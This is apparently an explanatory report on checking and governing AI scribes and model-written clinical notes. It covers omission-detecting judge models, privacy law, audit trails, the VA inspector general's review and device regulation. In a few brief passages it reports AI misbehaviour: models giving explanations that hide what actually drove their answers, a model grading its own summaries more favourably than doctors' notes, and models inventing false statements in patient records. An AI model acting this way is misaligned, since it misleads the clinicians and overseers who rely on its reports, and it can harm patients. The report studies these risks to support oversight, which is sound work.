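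The researchers have a commercial interest in evaluation tools and designed the fact-by-fact method themselves. Its first step also uses the same model that built the answer key, which could inflate its results. However, a separate method that used different prompts and had the judge model make the list did about as well in paired discrimination. A physician, who was one of the researchers, also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact version and an ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which judgement came from which, the physician agreed with the fact-by-fact version every time.

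### How many flags would be right?

The share of correct flags depends on how common omissions are. If p is the share of notes with an omission, d the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of other notes that it flags, then:

share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 15.4% have an omission, as in the census. Then 154 notes have an omission and 846 do not.

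| | Fact by fact | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 38 | 57 |
| False alarms | 23 | 52 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 52% |
| Notes with an omission but no flag | 116 | 97 |

With the single prompt, a doctor would open 109 flagged notes to find 57 omissions, which may be worthwhile if some concern allergies or doses. But the lack of a flag would offer little reassurance, because 97 of the 891 unflagged notes (11%) would still have an omission, compared with 15.4% of all notes before the check.

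These estimates are rough because the 6.2% false-alarm rate comes from seven of 112 clean notes. The true rate could be from about 3% to 12%, so the share of correct flags could be between 35% and 68%. That share would also fall if the scribe made fewer omissions. If only 5% of notes had an omission, about a quarter of the single prompt's flags would be correct.

### Real scribe notes need new thresholds

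The clean notes in the benchmark are unusually complete because the researchers had repaired them. To see how both versions handle ordinary notes, the researchers ran them on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in the census. In the census, 87 of these notes had a confirmed omission and the other 174 had no confirmed error.

Both versions flagged far more notes than before. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 44.2% of those without one. The fact-by-fact version flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively. At the single prompt's rates, the clinic in the example would receive about 505 flags per 1,000 notes, and only about a quarter of them would be correct.

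Some of these false alarms were probably real omissions, because the census used a strict standard. Even so, a system that flags half of all notes is of little use to a busy doctor.

The researchers then used the commercial notes to set a new threshold for the single prompt. It caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and falsely flagged 5.2% of the others, close to its performance on the benchmark. A hospital would therefore need a set of its own notes that people have already checked to choose a threshold. The researchers didn't try a new threshold for the fact-by-fact version. That version flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them it appeared to identify the same missing fact as the census.

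### When the judge and the writer are the same model

A judge from the same model family as the writer may share its gaps in knowledge. The model in the NHS medication study that mistook a brand of heart medicine for an opioid would probably accept the same mistake in a note it didn't write. The judge may also give higher ratings to text that resembles its own.

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) shows how results can be hard to trust when a model grades its own work. The researchers prompted GPT-4o mini to write discharge summaries for 401 newborns in an Indian intensive care unit. The same model then graded its own summaries and the doctors' against a checklist that clinicians had designed, scoring its own 0.91 for completeness and the doctors' 0.67. The researchers had also revised the writing prompts over 15 rounds, using omissions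 as feedback, which could have tailored the summaries to the checklist.

The model's summaries may have been more complete, but about half of the difference in error counts came from vital signs, such as blood pressure, which a doctor might leave out of a discharge summary on purpose. No clinician scored the summaries, and the list of limitations does not mention that the model judged its own summaries. The paper's hallucination scores are also inconsistent. The model scores better than the doctors in the abstract (0.95 against 0.78) but worse in the discussion (0.692 against 0.738).

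VeriFact also used one model to write and to judge, but clinicians independently labelled every statement. If the judge had marked its own mistakes as correct, it would have agreed with the clinicians less often. For the final version, the researchers also tried judges from other model families, including Qwen and Gemma (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). Neither project measured how much a shared family affects a judge's verdicts, so using a different family is a sensible precaution with an uncertain benefit.

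*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used several models as judges. Clinicians chose the key facts for each hospital stay, and the models voted on whether a summary included them. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians more closely than a single expert did (81% against 67%, after correction for chance agreement). This suggests that models can check for missing facts quite well when people list the facts first, but writing a list for every patient would take up much of the time that the judge is meant to save.

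### What still gets through

The hardest omissions to detect are facts that are missing from their proper place but appear elsewhere in the note. In 57 of the benchmark's pairs, the main statement of a fact was missing but a full second mention remained. The fact-by-fact version flagged none of these notes and the single prompt flagged four. The second mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor who reads only one section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not yet tested this.

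A judge also can't correct its source, so it will miss anything the speech recogniser misheard or the microphone didn't pick up. If the model leaves a fact off its list, the judge won't notice that the fact is missing.

An imperfect judge could still help if it catches omissions that doctors miss. Suppose a doctor catches a third of omissions, roughly the rate for all errors in the planted-error study, and the single prompt flags 37%. If they don't tend to miss the same ones, together they would miss about 42%, compared with 67% for the doctor alone. This assumes the doctor acts on every correct flag, but if half of the flags are false, some doctors will probably start to ignore them.

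## What happens to the patient's data, and can the model's work be traced later?

A US hospital can usually send patient records to a model company without asking the patients, if the hospital and the company have signed the right contract. Finding out later what the model did with a record is often harder. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) approved two chat tools for use with patient information, but it can't tell which notes in its records the tools helped write.

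### When a hospital may share records

The US privacy law HIPAA covers "protected health information", which is health information that can be tied to a person. Hospitals and clinics can use and share this information without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", such as quality reviews. An outside company that handles the information on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" and must sign a business associate agreement with the hospital. According to HIPAA Journal, if a hospital has such an agreement with Abridge, a company that makes an AI scribe, HIPAA does not require the patient's consent.

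The agreement must state what the company may do with the records. The company must protect them, report breaches and any use the agreement does not allow, and return or destroy the records when the contract ends, if feasible. It must also bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions, which matters for scribes because the supplier may rent its model from a second company that runs it on a third company's computers.

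A business associate agreement does not cover accuracy, so a supplier can truthfully advertise a "HIPAA-compliant" scribe that nobody has tested on a real consultation.

HIPAA stops applying once a hospital or its supplier has de-identified the data, which it can do in two ways:

- **Safe harbour.** Someone removes 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, voice prints and all dates more precise than a year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the rest could identify the patient.
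- **Expert determination.** A qualified expert concludes, and documents, that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

Free text is difficult to de-identify by either route. A note might contain none of the 18 identifiers but mention that the patient is the only vet on a small island. Removing too much also causes problems. In Williams and colleagues' study of emergency department summaries, GPT-4 guessed at words that de-identification had deleted. Without exact dates, a model also can't determine which of two medicine lists is newer. De-identification is therefore more useful for research than for care, where the finished note has to go back into the right patient's record.

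### Retention and training

The agreement may also allow the supplier to de-identify records for its own purposes. Once they are de-identified, HIPAA no longer limits how the supplier uses them, including to train models. Pursuit's *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes* cites Microsoft's Dragon Copilot as an example of a scribe whose maker trains its models on de-identified patient data.

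In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare. OpenAI offers a business associate agreement for its product and has committed not to train on customers' content. Anthropic has made a similar commitment about health data. Google and Microsoft offer models through cloud services that their business associate agreements can cover. Consumer versions of these companies' chatbots have different terms, and some use conversations for training unless the user changes a setting.

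A company that promises not to train on patient data may still store it. OpenAI's standard terms for developers, for example, have allowed it to keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, though approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. A court can also override a deletion policy. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted several months. The order did not cover enterprise customers or those with a zero-retention arrangement. Terms differ between products from the same company and change often, so a hospital needs to read the contract for the product it is buying.

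### Cloud or local models

A hospital can avoid sending records to a model company by running a model on its own computers. This requires a model with published weights, such as Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate model in the Finnish study of breast cancer records. The hospital then decides how long to keep prompts, and the model changes only when the hospital changes it.

A hospital that runs a model locally has to buy the hardware, install security updates and employ people who can run the system. Most of the strongest commercial models are available only through the cloud. A local model also doesn't protect records from criminals who break into the hospital's network, and a small clinic may well be worse at security than a large cloud company. For a large hospital with good engineers, the main advantage of a local model may be control over versions and logs rather than secrecy.

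### Can a model reveal records it was trained on?

Language models can memorise parts of their training text, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised and checked them against the training data. They confirmed that 604 were memorised, including dozens with people's names or contact details.

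A later paper, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), found that larger models memorise more of their training data, and that models are more likely to memorise passages that appear in it more often. Repetition is a concern with medical records because clinicians copy so much text from one note to the next.

The best-known test on clinical notes was more reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman and colleagues trained a small model on MIMIC-III notes into which they had inserted invented patient names. Simple methods failed to get the model to link names to illnesses. But BERT predicts missing words instead of writing long passages, and the researchers warned that stronger attacks might succeed. The result is weak evidence about a large modern model trained on millions of notes. A hospital that trains its own model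 should therefore guard the weights about as carefully as the notes.

Zero-shot use avoids this risk for the hospital's own patients, provided the supplier does not later train on the stored prompts, because the records pass through the context window without changing the weights. If the model runs in the cloud, the records still leave the hospital, and anyone who breaks into the supplier's logs can read them directly.

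Staff can also bypass the approved system. A doctor who pastes a chart into a personal chatbot account sends protected health information to a company with no business associate agreement, and the hospital will probably never know. Nobody has a good count of how often this happens. Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* reports that 95% of organisations know of staff using AI tools in email, but Paubox sells email security, and the figure doesn't measure how many of those emails contain patient data. Banning such tools without offering an approved one may encourage staff to hide their use.

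### Security rules and lawsuits in the United States

The HIPAA Security Rule sets out how organisations must protect electronic health information. It has changed little since 2003, apart from an update in 2013. In January 2025 the US health department proposed a much stricter version that would require encryption and multi-factor login. The department planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but has since moved the target to July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026). In November, the association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) still treated both a final rule and a new proposal as possible.

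The association represents companies that make record systems, so it has an interest in a milder rule. It estimated that complying would take one such company more than 12,700 hours. The old rule remains in force in the meantime and already requires organisations to assess their security risks and log activity in systems that hold patient data.

Most of the legal trouble over scribes so far has come from state laws on recording conversations rather than from HIPAA. HIPAA Journal notes that one lawsuit over Abridge's scribe does not allege a HIPAA violation at all. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, and hospitals there face at least two suits:

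- Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego for allegedly recording his visit without consent, according to This Week Health's *Patient Sues Sharp Healthcare Over Unauthorized AI Recording Violations* (2025). Paubox adds that the suit accuses Sharp of putting statements in patients' charts that they had consented when they had not.
- Three patients sued Sutter Health and a second provider in federal court in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent* describes their claim that they received no clear notice of the recording.

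*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a similar case under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Lawyers expect the trend to continue. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes ongoing claims against all kinds of AI products that process conversations, including tools that take notes in business meetings.

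A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio also concerns training AI. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports that the hospital allegedly let Abridge use recordings of children's visits, including mental health visits, to improve its products. The parent who brought the case claims that nobody told them the scribe was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and describes the technology it uses as secure and HIPAA-compliant. Even if the technology is secure and compliant, that would not settle whether the parents agreed to the recording.

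### Differences in Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it differ from HIPAA in several ways that matter for language models:

| | HIPAA (US) | GDPR (EU and UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Most health care providers, health insurers, and companies that handle records for them | Almost any organisation that handles personal data |
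| Sharing records with a supplier | Allowed for treatment, payment and operations, with a business associate agreement | Needs a general legal basis, a further condition for health data (such as providing care) and a contract with the supplier |
| Data with identifiers removed | Outside the law after either de-identification route | Outside the law only if nobody could reasonably be identified |
| Risky new uses | The organisation must analyse security risks | The organisation must assess the effects on people's rights before it starts |
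| Breaches | Patients must hear within 60 days | The regulator must normally hear within 72 hours |
| Requests for correction | 60 days to act, with one extension of 30 days | One month, with a possible extension of two |

The difference in the first row means that US patients lose protection when they move their own data. If a patient uploads a visit note to a consumer health app, HIPAA generally no longer covers that copy, whereas in Europe the app company has to follow the GDPR. The difference in the third row matters for training. A set of notes that meets HIPAA's safe harbour test may still be personal data in Europe, so a supplier can't assume that it may train a model on the same notes in both places.

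Under the GDPR, a European hospital would normally rely on its duty to provide care, rather than on consent, as its legal basis for using patient data, although it must still tell patients what it does with it. British doctors also owe patients a common-law duty of confidentiality. Australia has its own privacy law, and in *Off the Record*, Digital Rights Watch asks the regulator to specify when clinics need consent to use a scribe and to confirm that patients can refuse one without losing care.

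### What an audit trail has to contain

Suppose the woman with the cough returns a year after her visit, and her record gives her losartan dose as 15 milligrams. Her doctor wants to know where the error came from. An audit trail is a stored account of how the document came about, and this one would need the following:

| Item | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The recording, or the exact documents the model received | Whether the doctor said "fifty" |
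| The transcript, or the passages that a search retrieved | Whether the speech recogniser heard "fifteen" |
| The full prompt, including the supplier's hidden instructions | Whether an instruction could have caused the error |
| The model's name, exact version and settings | Which other notes came from the same set-up |
| The draft before anyone edited it | Whether the model changed the dose |
| Every edit, with its author and time | Whether the doctor changed the dose by mistake |
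| The signature and its time | Who approved the note, and how long after the visit |
| A list of where the text went next | Who else needs the correction |

Each possible cause needs a different remedy. If the transcript has "50" and the draft has "15", the model made the error, and the hospital should look for the same mistake in other notes from that model version. If the draft has "50" and the signed note has "15", the error was introduced after the model wrote the draft. A hospital that has only the signed note can't tell these cases apart.

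Text takes little space to store. The median patient's notes in the study of emergency department records would take up about 350 kilobytes. A hospital that saved 1,000 prompts of that size every day would need about 130 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Audio takes more space and is much more sensitive.

### Why ordinary records are not enough

Hospitals already log who opens each patient's record and when. These logs can help identify employees who look at records without a valid reason, but they don't contain the prompt given to a model or the draft it produced. If a doctor pastes text from a chat tool into a note, the log may look the same as if the doctor had typed it.

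A signature shows who took responsibility for the final text, but not who or what wrote it. Standard phrases in a note are also weak evidence of what happened during the visit. If the allegation against Sharp HealthCare is true, the software or a template inserted a statement into charts that patients had consented, whether or not they had.

Asking the model why it wrote something does not help either. A model generates its explanation the same way as any other text, and it can't look up the calculation that produced the earlier draft. In a new session it doesn't even have the earlier conversation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

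Kernberg and colleagues found that the same transcript can produce a different note each time, so running the request again may not recover the original draft. Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how often a particular error occurs, but only if the hospital can use the same version of the model.

The version of the model that was used may no longer exist. Suppliers can replace the model behind a product without telling its users, and developers retire old models. Some developers let customers ask for a fixed, dated version, which delays the problem. A hospital that buys a finished product may need a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes and record which version ran on which day. A name such as "GPT-4" is too vague for this record because it can cover several versions that behave differently. Changes to the software around the model also matter. One of the VA's chat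 tools could not search the web when inspectors reviewed it, but could by the time they published their report.

### The Department of Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the largest health systems in the United States. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent internal watchdog, began reviewing the use of chat tools in patient care in October 2025. The OIG published its findings in June 2026 as *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*.

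The VA had approved two general-purpose tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for use with patient information. Staff pasted in clinical information with a prompt and could copy the answer into the record. The department could not measure how often they did this. The nearest indicator was activity on two internal discussion sites about AI, which had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Many of those people may never have used the tools for patient care.

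Staff had also built an app for sharing prompts. The inspectors found 135 prompts in it, 79 of them clinical. Of the clinical prompts, 56 were for writing notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. The VA offered training and tips but did not centrally check the prompts or their output. One of the VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

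The department was much stricter about a scribe that it was piloting for similar work. US government policy requires agencies to identify "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on, among other things, health and safety. Diagnosis and treatment are among the policy's examples. The VA put the scribe in this category, which meant that it had to:

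- test the scribe before deployment and assess its likely impact
- monitor its performance and any harm
- train users and provide extra human oversight
- offer a way to appeal or seek a remedy
- take feedback from users and the public.

The VA did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, so none of these requirements applied to them. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that the department did give that label to 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory.

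VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, such as a visit note based on a transcript. The leaders did have some support in government policy, since the memorandum that defines high-impact AI also tells agencies to remove needless bureaucracy. One leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

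The definition leaves room for disagreement too. A VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and always make the decisions themselves, which suggests that the output is not a "principal basis" for anything. The inspectors made a similar argument about their own work. They used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, checked its output against the sources, and concluded that this use was not high-impact. But their prompts were standardised and tested, unlike those in the staff app. The argument applies equally to the scribe, because clinicians have to review its drafts too. It is hard to see why a note drafted by the scribe should need safeguards that a note drafted by Copilot from the same transcript does not.

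### Errors that no report can show

The inspectors were especially concerned that the VA could not learn from mistakes. They had already warned in VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The people who introduced the tools had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety. The center's lead for AI reported a single meeting with the office responsible for digital health.

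VA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. That is almost no evidence that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and staff would probably file a wrong dose caused by AI as a medication error. The patient record also did not label AI-written text, so an investigator who suspected a chat tool could not confirm it or find other notes with the same fault. In 2025 the safety center had asked for AI to be added to the list of causes, but no decision had followed.

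The inspectors established that the VA would have been unlikely to notice if patients had been harmed, but they did not measure how often the two tools made errors or identify a patient who had come to harm. For error rates, they cited the study by Asgari and colleagues, which tested a different system on mock consultations.

They made three recommendations to the head of the health system:

1. Review how staff use the chat tools, and define which clinical uses are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
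2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for the scribe and other high-impact tools should also apply to the chat tools.
3. Build AI risks into the existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

The department agreed with the second and third recommendations, and agreed "in principle" with the first. It promised guidance that would require testing before deployment, continued monitoring and training for each type of use, with penalties for misuse. It also began work on an AI category for the reporting system and gave the safety center a place on a committee that assesses AI. The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, 15 months after the first warning. Staff can presumably keep using the tools until then.

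A new category in the reporting form will help only if the person filing the report knows AI was involved. A label that the software attaches automatically would be more reliable than staff memory. AI scribes that write directly into the record can add one easily, but text that a clinician pastes from a chat window is harder to mark. A label also can't show how much of the text the clinician rewrote, so it works best with the stored draft.

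### Keep the evidence or delete it?

An audit trail conflicts with privacy because it requires a hospital to keep the most sensitive material. A recording of a visit may include a patient's remarks about a spouse or an employer that never reach the note. A thief could steal any stored recording, or a lawyer could demand it. According to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), health systems often have policies to delete scribes' recordings and transcripts quickly.

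Deletion also removes evidence that could help either side in a dispute. Maurice Blackburn, an Australian law firm, points out that a transcript could prove that a doctor gave clear advice or ignored something important. To rely on the transcript in court, the clinic would have to show that it is authentic, time-stamped and unaltered.

Patients may not be able to get a recording even while it exists. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a judge in Washington state ruled that a patient had no legal right to one. The judge treated the audio as administrative material, similar to a doctor's handwritten notes. This is one of the first such US rulings, and other courts could decide differently. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that more such disputes may follow. Under the GDPR, a recording is personal data,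 so a patient can normally ask for a copy if the clinic still has it.

A reasonable compromise is to keep some parts of the audit trail longer than others. The draft, the edits and the model version reveal little that is not already in the signed note, so a hospital could keep them for as long as the note. It could delete the recording after a fixed period, unless a patient complains or a safety investigation begins. That period should be long enough for the patient to read the note first, and seven days may be too short.

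New US rules announced in November should shorten patients' wait for their records (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test* reports that the deadline for providers to answer a request will fall from 30 days to 15 in July 2027. Many patients can already read their notes online sooner than that, but a letter from one doctor to another is easier to miss.

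Stored drafts also create a risk because they preserve errors that the doctor removed. If a model later searches the whole record, it could find a deleted false statement and repeat it. The audit trail should therefore be separate from the notes that clinicians and models use.

### Correcting a false statement

An Australian patient's experience shows why this evidence matters. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes how Rebecca Green agreed to let a urologist use AI to document her first appointment. After surgery for kidney stones in March, she read a letter that the urologist had sent to her family doctor. It stated that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken, and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney.

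A doctor who believed the mistake in the letter might have stopped looking for the real cause of Green's bleeding. She was also receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use would affect her case.

She complained, and the urologist apologised and corrected the letter. The urologist thought the error came from dictation or transcription but could not work out exactly how. It might have been a misheard word, a sentence the model invented or something else, and the scribe's part remains unproven.

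Once such a letter is corrected, the family doctor and anyone else who received it, such as an insurer, need the new version and have to remove the claim from any list or summary that already includes it. The clinic should keep the original, clearly marked as wrong, because another doctor may have acted on it. If a chart summary has repeated the claim, someone has to correct that too, or the next model to read the record may treat it as a second source.

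HIPAA helps with some of these steps. A US patient can ask a provider to amend the record, and a provider that agrees must make reasonable efforts to inform people who may rely on the old version. The provider can refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. Without a recording, the provider may have only the patient's word to weigh against a signed note. Green's urologist believed her, but a patient with a history of drug use might have found it much harder to get the same correction.

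All of this also depends on the patient reading the document. Green found the error herself and worried that other people would miss theirs. The urologist promised to review how the clinic used AI, but did not tell reporters what had changed. Since nobody established the cause, the clinic could not reliably check whether the same fault had affected other patients' letters.

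## What do regulators require before clinical use?

A company can sell an AI scribe in the United States or Great Britain without showing a medical device regulator how often its notes are wrong. Software that only transcribes or summarises generally falls outside medical device law. The law usually applies to software that its maker intends to suggest diagnoses or treatments, though the American regulator has decided not to enforce it in some of these cases.

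Whether a product is regulated as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which regulators judge mainly from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising. The underlying technology matters much less, so one product can be regulated as a device while another that runs on the same general-purpose model is not.

### The four American criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria that such software has to meet:

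1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

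Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, and its supplier doesn't have to send the FDA any evidence. For a device of moderate risk, the supplier normally has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. If no similar device exists, the supplier needs its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Suppliers of devices also have to report deaths and serious injuries.

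### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its current guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that the old version imposed conditions not in the law. For example, the FDA interpreted the third criterion to mean that software had to offer a choice of options, so a program that recommended a single diagnosis or treatment counted as a device.

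The FDA still considers such programs devices, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against all of them. According to National Law Review, this "enforcement discretion" requires that the recommendation be the only clinically appropriate option and that the software meet all the other criteria. Because guidance does not bind the FDA, the agency could change this policy without a new law.

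One of the FDA's examples is close to how language models are used on patient records. In this example, which Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes in full, software takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A professional then reviews, revises and finalises the draft. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) stresses that the software must not analyse the images themselves, and says the example gives only limited insight into the FDA's thinking on documentation tools.

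The small models in the Berlin study of stroke reports often hallucinated on a very similar task. A current product would probably do better, but a supplier that relies on enforcement discretion does not have to show the FDA that its product does.

### Three cases

The scribe's note about the woman with the cough makes no recommendation, so the scribe has no medical purpose and doesn't need the exemption. Recording the conversation is also acceptable under the first criterion, because speech used for a note is not a measurement of the body. Software that analysed the sound of her cough for signs of disease would probably be a device. The scribe's status depends on what the supplier intends it to do, so the false line "lungs clear" does not change it.

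**A chart summary** is closer to counting as a medical device. The FDA cites a 2014 government report that counted "focused patient data reports and summaries" as a form of decision support. A summary that only condenses existing notes probably still falls outside device law. Software that read a patient's raw heart tracing instead of the cardiologist's report on it would fail the first criterion. If the software flagged which problem needs attention next, it would be making a recommendation, and the doctor would have to be able to review the basis for it, which is easier if each statement links to its source.

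Suppose the software adds a diagnosis to its summary, "cough caused by ramipril". Because this is a single diagnosis, the software is formally a device. Whether the FDA would enforce the rules depends on whether this is the only clinically appropriate answer. The cough eased after the patient stopped taking the drug, which suggests the drug caused it, but a cough from a virus can also fade within weeks. Covington notes that the guidance does not define how a developer should decide when only one answer is appropriate. The developer of a program that recommends one antibiotic for one infection can decide this in advance, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't, because the model may propose a diagnosis for any patient.

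A list of possible causes with reasons for each would fit the third criterion better. The fourth would still be hard to meet, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

### Other American rules

A federal rule known as HTI-1 covers AI in certified record software, which most US hospitals use. Since January 2025, developers that supply predictive tools as part of this software have had to tell users each tool's intended use, what data it was trained on and how it was tested, among other details. The definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to include some language models. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, and it does not cover an AI scribe that a hospital buys separately from another company. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements. The proposal changes nothing unless a final version takes effect, so a hospital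 that wants this information can check whether one has, or require the disclosure in its contract.

State laws mostly concern disclosure and review. The table shows three of them beside the national rules and guidance:

| Source | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Cures Act, 2016 | Yes, on suppliers | Software outside the exemption must follow device law if it has a medical purpose |
| FDA guidance, January 2026 | No | Sets out how the FDA reads the exemption and when it will not enforce device rules |
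| HTI-1 | Yes, on developers of certified record software | Details of the predictive tools they supply |
| California, AB 3030 | Yes, on clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices | A notice on AI-written messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them |
| Texas, SB 1188 | Yes, on practitioners who use AI for diagnosis | Telling patients, and reviewing all records that the AI creates |
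| Illinois, therapy law of 2025 | Yes, on therapists | Written notice and consent before AI processes a recorded session |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, September 2025 | No | Local governance, monitoring, staff training and other measures |

The California law does not require a notice to the patient if the message has been reviewed. Physicians missed many errors in such messages in the planted-error study, so a reviewed message can still be wrong and carry no notice.

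The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, have issued guidance that asks hospitals to assess risks and bias, protect data, and report AI-related safety events confidentially. A hospital cannot lose its accreditation for ignoring the guidance, but many may follow it because accreditors sometimes turn voluntary guidance into standards.

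### Where Great Britain draws the line

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain. On 29 July 2026 it published guidance on scribes, the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), with nine worked examples. The first four rows below all assume that a clinician reviews the output:

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
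| Transcribes or summarises a consultation | No |
| Sorts details into lists of problems or medicines, with reminders about missing data | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary or letter, using the patient's record as well as the conversation | No |
| Summarises, with optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
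| Files notes and orders tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |
| Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses from test results | Yes |

A disclaimer does not stop a product from being a medical device if its supplier advertises a medical use elsewhere. The product in the fifth row is a device even though its maker describes it as purely administrative and warns users that it does not replace normal diagnosis.

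The MHRA's example covers only codes for terms that someone said explicitly, so it would not cover a product designed to infer "hypertension" from the change of tablets in the invented consultation. A product would not automatically become a device if the model made that inference by accident, but the MHRA expects manufacturers to design products to stay within their stated purpose, and it ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk.

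The evidence a device needs depends on its class. Manufacturers of devices in class I, the lowest class, declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. Devices in class IIa and above need a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that checks the manufacturer's evidence. Software that estimates the probability of a disease to guide treatment is normally class IIa. So is software whose maker claims that it helps clinicians diagnose, which probably includes most scribes that suggest diagnoses.

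### What the health service requires

In England, a scribe that is not a medical device still has to meet safety requirements. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* states that these apply to all digital products in the National Health Service (NHS). The supplier has to produce a clinical safety case under the DCB0129 standard, and the hospital or practice has to write its own under DCB0160. The hospital or practice's safety case includes a log of hazards, such as a missing allergy, and a monitoring plan. The hospital or practice also has to assess the effects on patients' privacy and assign a clinical safety officer.

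NHS England asks organisations to collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. They can run a pilot for up to four months, but the supplier must still follow all the rules. They should also ask the supplier for its rates of errors and omissions, but the guidance sets no maximum rate and no standard way to count, so figures from different suppliers may not be comparable.

*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, says boards should have, among other things, contracts that let the organisation check performance and manage changes throughout their term, including when the supplier updates the AI model. Such contracts are particularly useful for general-purpose models.

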